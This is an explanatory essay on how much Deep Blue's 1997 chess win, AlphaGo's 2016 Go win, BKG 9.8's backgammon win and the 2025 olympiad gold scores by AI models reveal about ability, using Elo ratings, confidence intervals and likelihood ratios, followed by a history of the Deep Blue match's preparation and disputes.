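# What Landmark AI Contest Wins Show: Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

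## Three contests and the argument from a win to a capability

Much of what the public knows about progress in artificial intelligence comes from three contests. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI model had reached a gold-medal score on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. Commentators took each result as evidence that computers had mastered chess, Go or mathematical reasoning, and sometimes that they would soon master much else. Whether one win can support such a conclusion depends on how the contest worked and on what happened before and after it.

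### The contests

A chess match is a series of games in which a win earns one point and a draw earns each side half a point. Deep Blue first played Kasparov over six games in Philadelphia in February 1996 and lost 4–2. The rematch, in New York in May 1997, also had six games, played under ordinary tournament time limits. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the machine, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were draws, which left the players level at 2.5 points each. Deep Blue won the sixth game and the match, 3.5–2.5.

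Deep Blue searched through possible sequences of moves, evaluating 200 million positions per second and scoring each with a formula that IBM's engineers had refined with advice from grandmasters. Its developers, including Hoane and Hsu (2001), also attributed its success to specialised chips, many processors working in parallel and a database of grandmaster games.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensation points, called komi. In Seoul the komi was 7.5, and the half point ruled out ties, so the match score is a count of games won. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), written by DeepMind's chief executive before play began, listed five games between 9 and 15 March 2016, with no handicap and a prize of $1 million. Each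 player had two hours per game, followed by three countdown periods of 60 seconds. All five games would be played even if one side had already won three. AlphaGo won the first three, lost the fourth and won the fifth, for a final score of 4–1.

AlphaGo also searched, but it used two neural networks (programs that learn from examples) to keep the search small. One proposed promising moves and the other estimated which side was winning. The program had learned from 160,000 human games and then from millions of games against itself. In October 2015 an earlier version had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Lee had only those five games to judge it by. He predicted that he would win 5–0, or 4–1 on a bad day, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. The version he met in Seoul was far stronger than the one Fan had faced.

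The IMO is an exam rather than a match. Each country may send up to six students, who work alone. On each of two days, they have 4.5 hours to answer three problems with written proofs. Official graders, called coordinators, agree on each student's marks with the leaders of the student's team. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Partial credit is scarce, and according to the research group Epoch AI, a correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point.

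Medals at the IMO depend on rank, with gold going to roughly the top 8%, so the score that earns one moves from year to year. The official table, the IMO's *Results*, puts the gold cutoff at 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. In 2025, 72 of the 630 contestants reached it. (Readers may also meet the figure of 67, which appeared in Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025); the official table does not support it.)

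The students sat the 2025 papers on 15 and 16 July on Australia's Sunshine Coast. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, in a post by its researcher Alexander Wei that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced. Google DeepMind announced its own on 21 July, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Both companies used large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, which wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Each model solved the first five problems completely and failed on the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42.

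That score was exactly the cutoff for gold, so one lost mark would have meant silver. It was also a common score among the medallists. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) show that three of the six British students matched the models' marks on every problem, with five sevens and a zero. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold*, counted 26 students who scored higher than the two models, five of them with a perfect 42.

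"Win" is a slightly loose term for these results, because neither model competed against the students for a medal. The grading also differed, with IMO coordinators marking Google DeepMind's proofs and three former medallists marking OpenAI's. The score was a clear advance on the year before, when Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned 28 points, one short of gold. Those systems needed two to three days of computation, and experts had to translate the problems into formal languages for them. In July 2026, Huawei and the social-media company Xiaohongshu both reported perfect scores on that year's problems, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

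### Why people rely on contests

The usual way to measure an AI system is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Benchmarks are cheap and can be large, but their questions tend to end up on the internet and then in companies' training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Contest problems are new, because the IMO's organisers keep theirs secret until the exam, and a strong opponent in chess or Go soon steers the game into positions that no one has played before.

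The opposition is also strong, which makes the result easy for everyone to gauge. Kasparov was world champion, and Hassabis described Lee as the top Go player of the previous decade. The olympiad's contestants are younger but also strong. Epoch AI notes that at least a third of the winners of the Fields Medal, often likened to a Nobel Prize for mathematics, had won IMO medals in their youth.

The contests were also public. DeepMind streamed the Seoul games live, with professionals commenting on each move, and Google DeepMind put its olympiad proofs online, where any mathematician could look for a gap. A public date also lets people commit to a prediction beforehand, as Lee and Epoch AI did. Shortly before the 2025 olympiad, Epoch AI's analyst gave a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a truly creative solution or solve the third or sixth problem, which are normally the hardest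 of each day. Two models then solved the third. In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the same analyst argued that this particular third problem had turned out to be surprisingly straightforward, so solving it showed little that was new. Readers may accept that explanation or suspect it is merely convenient, but the forecast is on the record, and a company's private tests rarely give outsiders anything similar.

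These advantages are real, and they explain why a contest can persuade people whom a table of benchmark scores would not. They make a contest a good test, but what a good test shows depends on the claim being considered.

### Three kinds of claim

AlphaGo's win in the first game in Seoul was enough to establish that a program could beat one of the world's best players in an even game. It was an existence proof, which shows that a system did something at least once but not how often it can do it. Existence proofs matter most when informed people doubt that the thing is possible, and in early 2016 many experts thought a victory over a top professional was still a decade away.

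A strength estimate is more informative. It measures how well a system performs on average against stated opponents or problems, and it includes a margin of error. DeepMind had one before the match, from testing the 2015 version of AlphaGo against other Go programs. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games. With that many games, the margin is narrow, and the result is consistent with a true win rate from about 98.9% to just under 100%. But the estimate applies to those opponents, and the best of them played at the level of a good amateur, so it gave little guidance about AlphaGo's chances against Lee.

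The broadest claims are about general ability. A news report on the last game, *Google computer wins final game against S. Korean Go master* (2016), described the victory as vindication for DeepMind, which had promoted AlphaGo as a new form of AI with a capacity for "intuitive" thought and wide uses in the real world. Five games of Go do not test for either, though both may have been reasonable to hope for.

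In everyday talk, people move from "the computer beat the champion" to "the computer is better than the champion" and then to "the computer can think" without separating the three claims. Each later claim needs support that the previous one did not.

### The argument in five premises

Laid out in full, the argument begins with a system's win, or a medal-level score, and concludes that the system has some wider ability at the level of the people it was up against. It rests on five premises:

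1. The result was not luck.
2. The conditions were comparable to those of the human competitors.
3. The result was not selected from many attempts or bought with exceptional computing power.
4. It would recur.
5. The contest task stands for the wider ability.

Any of these can fail while the other four hold. A single fair game between two closely matched players will often have a winner, who may not be the stronger player. In an exam, luck comes mostly from the choice of problems. Epoch AI points out that different problems are hard for people and machines, while the medal cutoffs depend only on the human contestants' scores. If the problems happen to be easy for machines and hard for the human contestants, a machine can win gold more easily, and the reverse can also happen.

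As for conditions, a program might beat the champion a hundred times in a row because it has an hour for each move and the champion has a minute. The result would not be luck, and anyone could repeat it, but it would be a poor guide to a match on equal time. The disputes over the real contests are subtler. They concern such things as IBM's secret preparations for the 1997 rematch, or the IMO checking Google DeepMind's answers without examining the system that produced them.

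Selection is hard to see from outside. A company could enter ten contests in private, run them all honestly, and announce only the one that went well. Epoch AI raised a mild version of this worry before the 2025 olympiad. Its analyst had heard very little about AlphaProof since the 2024 result, although other well-known competitions had taken place in between, and suspected that Google might publish only if the new scores were impressive enough. Selection can also happen within a single contest, through a procedure called best-of-n, in which a system produces n answers to a problem and submits the one judged best. This multiplies its test-time compute, the computation it uses while playing or answering rather than during training. A proof that took a thousand attempts or a hall full of processors is still a proof, but the ability behind it requires much more computation than the same score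 achieved in one attempt on one machine.

Recurrence overlaps with luck but is distinct from it, because a system can deserve its win on the day and still fail to repeat it. The next set of problems may be of another type, or opponents may have learned where the system is weak. After Lee won the fourth game in Seoul, a professional commentator remarked that Lee now seemed able to read AlphaGo better, but Lee lost the fifth game. A five-game match cannot settle whether he or others would have found more weaknesses over fifty games.

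Unlike the other premises, the last one can't be secured by improving the contest. A pocket calculator would fairly win any championship in mental arithmetic, but nobody would credit it with mathematical talent. The inference is safer with people. A student who wins IMO gold is very likely good at other mathematics too, since these abilities tend to go together in humans. Nobody can assume that they go together in a machine, especially one built for the contest, such as Deep Blue, which only played chess. The 2025 models have a better case because Wei credited OpenAI's result to general-purpose methods rather than olympiad-specific techniques. That is a reason to test their other abilities, but it can't replace those tests.

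How many of the five premises someone needs depends on the claim. An existence proof needs very few. It holds even if the system had poor odds of success, made repeated attempts and used enormous amounts of computing, as long as it did the task without hidden human help. Epoch AI's analyst could therefore discount the days AlphaProof had taken over problems that students get hours to solve, because the interesting question was whether a machine could solve them at all, and engineers can usually make a working system faster later. That reasoning supports a claim of existence, but not the claim that AlphaProof was as good as a silver medallist under exam conditions. A strength estimate needs the first four premises, and a claim of general ability needs all five.

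The argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each a 90% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all five hold at only 59%. This figure is rough because the premises are not really independent. If a premise fails, the win no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true, so the arithmetic does not give it a 41% chance of being false. For example, if luck decided the sixth game in New York, Deep Blue may still have been the better player in May 1997, but we would need evidence other than the match score to show it.

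## How much a handful of games or problems can show

A weaker player sometimes wins a short match. Players' form varies from game to game, and over five or six games a couple of good or bad days can decide the result. The choice of problems can likewise decide an exam result. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how often a given result would occur if the machine were much worse than its human opponent, equal to it, or much better, and therefore which of these beliefs the result should change.

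### From a score to a rating

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised and the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970. Only the gap between two ratings matters. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, that player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 rating points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, a lead of 200 to 0.76, and a lead of 400 to 0.91, or about ten game points for every one the opponent takes. The formula can also convert a result into a rating gap. A player who takes a share s of the game points has performed 400 × log10(s / (1 − s)) rating points above the opponent.

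*Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* (Berg, 2020) checked the formula against 2.1 million tournament games. The player with the white pieces, who moves first, scored about 0.04 points per game more than the formula predicts, an advantage worth about 35 rating points. The other errors were smaller, with weaker players doing slightly better than expected against much stronger ones. In games between chess programs, the stronger program instead did better than its rating predicted. Neither set includes games between people and machines, so applying the formula to Kasparov and Deep Blue assumes that it holds for such games too, but it is good enough for rough figures.

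Berg also describes a model of luck that leads to the formula. Each player's performance varies from game to game around a typical level, and the player who performs better wins. On this model, a player rated 2,500 performs between 2,229 and 3,049 about 95% of the time, a range wide enough to make upsets common.

### Deep Blue's six games

Deep Blue took 3.5 of the 6 points in New York, a share of 0.583, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of about 58 rating points over Kasparov. That is the best single estimate from the match, but its margin of error is very wide.

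Deep Blue scored 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 in the six games. These scores have a standard deviation (a measure of how far results typically lie from their average) of 0.34. The average of six games varies less than a single game by a factor of the square root of six, so its standard deviation is 0.14. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side of the average, from 0.31 to 0.86, which is equivalent to a rating difference of −140 to +310 points. The match is therefore compatible with Deep Blue being anything from clearly weaker than Kasparov to far stronger. Even this interval is too narrow, because six games give a poor estimate of how much results vary. The usual correction for small samples widens it to roughly −250 to +660 points.

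If half of all games between equals are draws, a player no better than Kasparov would have had a 39% chance of winning the match. Berg found that equally matched players rated 2,500 and above draw about half the time, and Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, cites an estimate of more than 60% for strong grandmasters. In New York, three of the six games were draws. With a draw rate of a half, each game works like two coin tosses, where two heads are a win for Deep Blue, one is a draw and none is a loss. Each head is worth half a point, so Deep Blue needed at least seven heads in twelve tosses to win the match, which happens 39% of the time. Kasparov would also win 39% of such matches, and the rest would end 3–3. The draw rate hardly matters, since Deep Blue's chance would be 40% if two games in five were draws and 37% if three in five were.

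The advantage of the first move does not invalidate this calculation, because each side had White three times. It may well have affected individual games, though. White won all three decisive games, according to the game records in Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*.

Under the same assumptions, a player 100 points weaker than Kasparov would have won the match about one time in ten. A player who really was 58 points stronger would have failed to win it 38% of the time. Deep Blue would have had to keep scoring at the same rate for about 65 games before the interval ruled out equal strength. The six games from 1996 can't count toward that total, because an earlier version of the machine played them. Including them would put Kasparov ahead anyway, by 6.5 to 5.5.

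### AlphaGo's five games

AlphaGo's 4–1 win is more decisive, and its 0.8 share of the points converts into a rating lead of 241 points. But an equal player would do at least as well 19% of the time. With no draws, a five-game match between equals has 32 equally likely sequences of results. A given player wins exactly four games in five of those sequences and all five games in one, for a total of 6 out of 32.

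AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee, which gives a 95% interval of 28% to 99.5% for its true chance of winning a game, or a rating difference of about −160 to +920 points. Twelve wins in fifteen games, the same rate of success, would have made luck an unlikely explanation, since an equal player wins that many or more less than 2% of the time.

The 19% figure is the chance that an equal player would do this well, not the chance that AlphaGo and Lee were equal. To estimate the second, we also need to consider how likely the score would be at other levels of strength, and how plausible each level was before the match.

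### What a 4–1 score rules out

If AlphaGo's true chance of winning each game was p, the probability of four wins and one loss, in any order, is 5 × p⁴ × (1 − p). Statisticians call this the likelihood of p, and the ratio of two likelihoods measures how strongly the result favours one value over another. The table compares several values with p = 50%.

| True chance of winning a game | Rating lead over Lee | Probability of a 4–1 win | Compared with equal players |
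|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −512 | 0.003% | about 5,300 times less likely |
| 20% | −241 | 0.6% | 24 times less likely |
| 50% | 0 | 15.6% | |
| 80% | +241 | 41.0% | 2.6 times more likely |
| 95% | +512 | 20.4% | 1.3 times more likely |
| 99% | +798 | 4.8% | 3.3 times less likely |

The 4–1 score is strong evidence that AlphaGo was not far weaker than Lee, but it barely distinguishes an AlphaGo equal to Lee from one that wins 95% of games. Even an 80% win rate, which fits the score best, makes it less than three times as likely as equal strength does. Lee's single win is also evidence against AlphaGo being practically unbeatable, since a 99% win rate explains the score less well than equal strength does.

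An observer's odds after the match are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. An observer who thought AlphaGo was nine times as likely to have a 5% win rate against Lee as to be his equal would end up favouring equality by almost 600 to 1. An observer undecided between equality and a 95% win rate would move only from 50–50 to 57–43 in favour of the 95% rate.

Lee Sedol's own forecast of 5–0 or 4–1 was close to the first observer's view. If the machine wins one game in ten, those two scores together come up 92% of the time, and the actual result is about 350 times less likely than if the players were equal. *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (Youkyung Lee, 2016) reports that Lee judged AlphaGo to have been slightly weaker than him in October, thought it had not had enough time to improve, and said the outcome would be hard to guess in a year or two.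 "Slightly weaker" does not fit well with a forecast of 5–0, a score that is more likely than not only for a player about 330 rating points stronger. *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m* (Yoon, 2016) reports that Lee was more cautious the day before the first game, though still far from expecting to lose four. He conceded that AlphaGo could mimic human intuition to some extent and that a human mistake might lose him a game.

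Other people had less reason to change their minds. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, had given the two sides equal chances. For someone with that view, a 4–1 win was only mildly surprising, and it left open whether AlphaGo was slightly or enormously better than Lee Sedol. Later matches added more games, but with newer versions of the program.

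The chess match shows the same pattern, but more weakly. If we again treat each half point as a separate coin toss, Deep Blue's 3.5–2.5 score was more than 7,000 times as likely from an equal of Kasparov as from a machine 400 rating points weaker, and about 21 times as likely as from one 200 points weaker. It was also about twice as likely from an equal as from a machine 200 points stronger. The match was therefore very good evidence that Deep Blue played at Kasparov's level in 1997, but poor evidence that it was stronger than him.

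### Games that affect one another

All these figures assume that the games are independent, so the result of one does not change the chances in the next. Programmers who test chess engines make the same assumption when they calculate a "likelihood of superiority", the probability that one player is really the stronger given the score of a match. If every mix of wins, draws and losses is equally plausible beforehand, draws do not affect this probability, which is 69% for Deep Blue and 89% for AlphaGo. In *Likelihood of superiority*, a forum thread by Coulom and Halbersma, a user asked whether ten wins followed by ten losses would earn a higher rating. Coulom replied that the order makes no difference because the method assumes all results are independent.

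When a human is playing, earlier games may well affect later ones. In the second game against Deep Blue, Kasparov resigned in a position that may have been a draw, and the Chessprogramming wiki says he did not recover from the shock. If that is right, the last four games cannot count as four independent measurements of his normal strength. Lee's chances may also have changed as he learned how AlphaGo played. The colours in the last game depended on an earlier result too. They were supposed to be drawn by lot, but Lee, who had just won with White, asked for Black because he considered a win with Black more valuable, and DeepMind agreed.

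Dependence of this kind usually makes a short match even less informative. If the results of any two games have a fairly modest correlation of 0.2, six games provide only as much information about average strength as three independent games. This widens the interval around Deep Blue's 58 points by about another 40%, before any correction for small samples.

AlphaGo's four wins and one loss against Lee Sedol are strong evidence that it was not far weaker than him, even if the games were not independent. Under the extreme assumption that the match counts as only two independent wins, an equal player would win both games one time in four. A player with a 5% chance in each game would win both one time in 400, so the result would still be 100 times as likely for an equal player.

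### A champion beaten with help from the dice

Luck has decided at least one famous match between a program and a world champion. On 15 July 1979 in Monte Carlo, the backgammon program BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa, who had won the world title the day before, by 7–1. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, created the program. In *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, Berliner (1980) called the win the most important result until then in contests between machines and humans, but concluded that Villa was "certainly the better player".

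Backgammon is a race around a board in which dice determine how far the pieces can move. Players can also offer to double the stakes during a game, so one game may be worth several points. Villa and BKG played a match to seven points, and the program won four of the five games. AlphaGo beat Lee by the same score in games, 4–1.

Berliner's game-by-game account of the match in *Computer Backgammon* (1980) shows that two of those four wins were lucky. In the third game, Villa was winning and doubled the stakes. BKG should have declined and conceded one point, but it accepted. Bad rolls then forced Villa to leave a piece exposed, and BKG hit it and won. In the fifth game, BKG was behind in the race home until it outrolled Villa by 31 points over twelve turns each, which is luck that occurs about one time in fourteen. Even then it had only about a 20% chance of winning, but it rolled a double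 six, the best possible throw and a one-in-36 chance, and took its last four pieces off the board.

Berliner analysed the moves some weeks later and found that BKG had failed to make the best play in 8 of the 73 positions where it had a choice, while Villa had made the technically correct play almost every time. He also gave Villa's positions to the program. It chose a different move from Villa's in 29 of the 80 positions, and its move was clearly better in one of those and clearly worse in seven.

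A backgammon match to seven points can settle little, so BKG's win should not have been very surprising. Berliner thought a good intermediate player had about a one-in-three chance of beating a world-class opponent in a match of that length. The backgammon champion Paul Magriel, who had helped to develop BKG, had put its chances at 35–40%. Bookmakers' odds before the match, after allowing for their margin, implied about 38%. If an intermediate player wins a third of such matches and an equal player wins half, BKG's victory was only 1.5 times as likely if it was its opponent's equal as if it was an intermediate. Berliner still rated the program as an advanced intermediate. He wanted a longer series, and noted that an intermediate's chances would be considerably smaller in a match to 25 points. A rough calculation puts them at about one in five.

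Berliner himself raised the obvious objection to using this case against Deep Blue or AlphaGo, and he was right that a win in a game of skill and chance is never as convincing as one in a game of pure skill. A much weaker backgammon player still wins a good share of short matches, so a win is only weak evidence against the program being much weaker than its opponent. In chess or Go, a much weaker player almost never wins a match. Deep Blue and AlphaGo therefore showed that they were at least near their opponents' level, which BKG did not. But none of the three matches was long enough to show that the winner was the better player.

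The case also shows the value of evidence beyond the score. A close look at the moves suggested that Villa had played better than BKG. In AlphaGo's match, the evidence favoured the program in at least one game, since Lee said after the second that he had not felt ahead at any point. Expert judgement can be wrong, but it draws on a couple of hundred moves in a game rather than on a single result.

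### The six problems of the 2025 olympiad

The difficulty of the questions in an exam plays the same role as the strength of the opponent in a game. If someone solves every easy problem and no hard one, their ability lies somewhere between those two levels, and the wider the gap, the less precise the estimate. The problems at the 2025 Olympiad were unusually badly spaced in difficulty for this purpose.

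Evan Chen, a coach of the American olympiad team, rates problems on a scale he calls MOHS, on which 5 is easy and 50 is brutal. The ratings are subjective, but they carry a lot of weight among people who follow the competition. A normal IMO has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. Epoch AI set out the 2025 ratings along with its analyst's view of each problem:

| Problem | Subject | MOHS rating | What it takes |
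|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Doing the obvious thing |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Working through cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Doing the obvious thing |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long argument |

Since 2000, when Chen's ratings begin, only one other olympiad has had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems have been rated 50. A model that could solve problems rated up to 30 would have earned the same 35 points as one that could solve problems rated up to 45, so the contest could not reveal any new ability in that range.

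Earlier systems had already nearly matched or surpassed the level of the five solved problems. In May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad. AlphaProof, the specialised system from 2024, had solved one rated 40. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, gave the 2025 IMO problems to models that were already public. With repeated attempts, the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved the problem rated 25 and came fairly close on the two rated 15. Epoch AI's analyst concluded that the gold medals represented incremental progress. By the same reasoning, failing on the sixth problem ruled out only extremely rapid progress, because the problem was so hard that no language model found even the right final answer.

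The weak point of this argument is that Chen rates problems by how hard they are for people. The first problem was the easiest of the six for humans, but no public model solved it in MathArena's test. It concerns arrangements of lines covering a triangular grid of points. A person can see that one line must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller version of the same problem. Chen's solution covers this step in a sentence, while the two companies' models needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI's analyst guessed that these models had simply had more time to think. That may be right, but solving a problem that no public model had solved is some evidence of progress, and it counts for almost nothing on a scale of human difficulty.

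### Five proofs without a gap

Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability, because they could submit only one answer to each problem and all five proofs were complete, with no logical gaps. No program can check a proof written in ordinary prose, although mathematicians largely agree on what makes one valid. If models can learn to meet that standard consistently, they might also learn to do reliable work in other fields where experts recognise good work but cannot check it mechanically. An OpenAI researcher added that the company's model had at least recognised that it did not have the right answer to the sixth problem, which would also be a useful kind of reliability.

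A model that produces a valid proof half the time would get five out of five only 3% of the time. At 90% reliability the chance is 59%, which is about 19 times as high. But a perfect score is only 1.3 times as likely at 95% reliability as at 90%, the same ratio as between an equal AlphaGo and a dominant one in the earlier calculation. A perfect score on five problems is compatible with a true reliability as low as about 55%. The two companies' results together make ten proofs out of ten, but they came from two systems working on the same five problems. If one system had solved ten separate problems, that floor would rise to about 74%.

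These figures also slightly overstate the models' ability. They cover only the problems within the models' reach, and those five are judged to be within reach partly because the models solved them.

### Who learned something from the gold medals

Epoch AI concluded that "we" didn't learn much, but whether that is right depends on what a person believed in early July 2025. Someone who thought a language model could prove a medium-difficulty olympiad problem only one time in five would have put the probability of five complete proofs in five attempts at about 1 in 3,000, so the result should have overturned that belief. The belief was defensible, because none of the models that first attempted the American olympiad in March 2025 did well. Epoch AI agreed that anyone unaware that AI could already solve such problems should certainly change their view.

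A reader who had followed Deep Think and MathArena closely might have expected four or five solutions once it was clear how hard the problems were, and would have seen the medals as confirming a trend. Hajin Lee was in much the same position in 2016, when the 4–1 score astonished most of the Go world but was well within what she had thought possible.

The analyst's description of the result as an incremental step is hard to reconcile with what Epoch AI published a month earlier, before the exam. That article gave a 60% chance that some language model would solve three problems and earn a bronze or silver medal, and a 5% chance that one would solve the third or sixth problem. Solving five of the six problems requires solving at least one of those two, so the article allowed at most a 5% chance of a result that then occurred twice. It also stated that if language models solved either problem,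 it would be, at a minimum, "a leap forward in their proof-writing capabilities".

This can be consistent, even if it looks like moving the goalposts, because the third problem is normally hard and this one wasn't. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gave a 10% chance to the new models having reached a higher level of ability. If a higher-level model would solve a hard third problem half the time and a model at the old level 2% of the time, seeing it solved should raise the 10% to 74%. If the problem turns out to be of medium difficulty, those chances might be 80% for a higher-level model and 40% for one at the old level, and the 10% should rise only to 18%. Most of the surprise came from the problem being easier than usual.

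How convincing this is depends on how much one trusts a subjective rating of 25. The analyst had at least said beforehand that medals were a fickle metric and that the details of the problems would matter more than the medal's colour. He had also written that a silver or gold for a language model would mean such models were getting better at proofs, and his later remarks about reliability fit that. "We didn't learn much" is a fair verdict on creative problem-solving, which the five easier problems hardly tested, but it is too strong for proof-writing, where even a well-informed forecaster had expected weaker results.

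People with very high expectations could learn the least from the results. Someone who believed that the new models could solve half of all problems rated 50 saw both models fail the only such problem. If the failures were independent, they favor the view that such problems were out of reach over that belief by 4 to 1. The true ratio is probably nearer 2 to 1, because both models faced the same problem and may have found it hard for the same reasons.

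## Preparation, secrecy and changes between games in the chess and Go matches

The time limits in New York and Seoul were the same for both sides, but the human player was worse off on several other points that affect fairness. Top players prepare for a particular opponent, so it matters whether each can study the other's past games. It also matters how freely each side may adapt between games, how much rest the players get, and whether the loser can have a rematch after seeing what the opponent can do. In New York, the human player also came to suspect that people were choosing some of the machine's moves.

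### What each side knew before New York

Anyone could study Kasparov's games, and programmers could buy discs holding hundreds of thousands of grandmaster games (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*). Kasparov had much less information about Deep Blue. He told Doggers, in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, that he had insisted on seeing the machine's games before the rematch and that IBM had agreed. But the contract covered only games from official competitions, and the new machine had never played outside the laboratory. "Professionally, that was very stupid of me," he said. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, had played exhibition games around the country, but it was a poor guide to how the full machine would play.

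IBM prepared Deep Blue in secret. It employed the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin full-time from August 1996. Benjamin played against the computer every day, taking back moves and trying others until he found a weakness. The Spanish grandmaster Miguel Illescas and several New York grandmasters also tested it. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the computer's chips, described this work in *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (Spicer, 2005).

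One weakness was in the placement of rooks. Rooks are strong on an open file, a column with no pawns on it, so programs put them there as soon as they could, which usually led to an exchange of rooks that gained nothing. Benjamin explained that it can be better to line up pieces on a closed file and choose when to open it. Hsu built a bonus for this into the chip, and it mattered in the second game.

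Kasparov prepared as if Deep Blue were an ordinary chess program. He planned to play slowly and wait for the positional mistakes that programs usually made. His team also convinced itself that Deep Blue took its opening moves from ChessGenius, a commercial program. Malcolm Pein, a chess master who bought them a copy, told Doggers he had been certain they were wrong. Schaeffer and Plaat partly blame Kasparov, who refused to believe that Deep Blue could be much better than commercial programs. That is fair, but he would have known better if he had seen a few of its recent games.

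### The bug in game 1

Kasparov won the first game on 3 May. On its 44th move, in a losing position, Deep Blue made a rook move that puzzled him. According to *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, the move allegedly came from a bug in which the program could not settle on a move and fell back on a fail-safe. Nate Silver has proposed that Kasparov lost the next game because he took the move as a sign of superior intelligence. An article in The Conversation repeats the idea that Deep Blue won the match only because of the bug.

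The evidence from the time is against this story. Schaeffer and Plaat describe an exuberant Kasparov answering questions from the audience after the game, and they judged that Deep Blue had played just as he expected. Kasparov agreed a week later, according to Weber's New York Times report, *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (1997). He said he had been sure that the computer would make certain kinds of mistakes, "and I was correct in Game ...". He traced his troubles to the second game.

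IBM fixed the bug before the next game. The rules allowed changes to the program between games but not during them. Benjamin discussed these changes in reader comments signed with his name under *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015), an article by the chess writer Albert Silver. He wrote that the team had made some changes, "just as people are allowed to do", and called the idea that IBM had altered the program during play complete nonsense.

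Changing a program between games is only partly like a human player's overnight adjustments. A player can drop a bad opening or resolve to be more careful, but bad habits usually persist, and opponents rely on that when they study the player's games. A programmer can remove a fault completely, making whatever the opponent has learned about it useless. Kasparov complained that after the first game the computer "stopped making those mistakes". Nobody has shown that IBM's overnight changes were the reason, since different positions also bring out different weaknesses.

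### Game 2 and the suspicion of human help

Kasparov had Black the next day. According to his adviser Michael Khodarkovsky, writing with Leonid Shamkovich in *A new era*, he decided just before the game to play a variation that he hoped was not in the computer's database. It led to the kind of closed position that programs usually played badly. Deep Blue lined up its heavy pieces on a file that was still closed, as Benjamin had taught the team, and Kasparov had to defend for the whole game.

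On move 36, Deep Blue could have won two pawns with its queen. Most programs of the day would have done so, but this would have given Kasparov chances to counterattack. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and then moved a bishop to e4, which blocked the counterattack. Kasparov resigned eight moves later.

By the next day, people following the game on the internet had found that Kasparov could have drawn. Moving his queen to e3 would have let him check the white king again and again, a draw known as perpetual check. He had missed it because he assumed that such a strong machine would never allow it. If he had drawn and the other games had gone the same way, the match would have ended 3–3. Whether the position was a draw is still not quite settled. In the forum thread *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, one participant reports that Kasparov calls the final position lost in his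 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, while another insists that the queen move draws.

After the third game, Kasparov publicly suggested that people might have chosen some of Deep Blue's moves in the second. He thought only the world's best players could have found the bishop move, and he could not see how a machine able to find it could also miss an easy draw. Schaeffer and Plaat answer that the two problems required different depths of search. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of its usual three. It first ranked the queen move higher, but switched when a deeper search showed how much counterplay that would give Kasparov. The draw, by perpetual check, lay a few moves beyond the limit of its search. They add that Kasparov had also missed the draw, so it may not have been so easy to find.

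This explanation convincingly shows how a computer could have played both the strong move and the weak one, but it does not show that nobody interfered. Kasparov asked for printouts of the machine's calculations, and IBM refused to supply them during the match. According to Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007), Benjamin later explained that during a match, nobody would expect a human player to reveal every variation he had considered.

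Unlike a human player, who sits at the board in full view, Deep Blue stood in a locked room down the hall. An IBM employee at the board typed in Kasparov's moves and played the machine's replies. The computer scientist Ken Thompson monitored the machine's side of the match as an outside expert. Kasparov told Doggers that this was not enough, because the computer crashed more than once during play and no observer could know what happened when the team restarted it.

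### Three draws and a 19-move loss

The next three games were draws, and Kasparov had the better chances in them. Schaeffer and Plaat report that he missed at least one win in the fourth game while short of time. Silver (2015), in *Komodo 8*, went back over the match with a modern chess program and found another missed win. Kasparov has said that he missed a win in the fifth game. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played the better chess overall but failed to use his opportunities.

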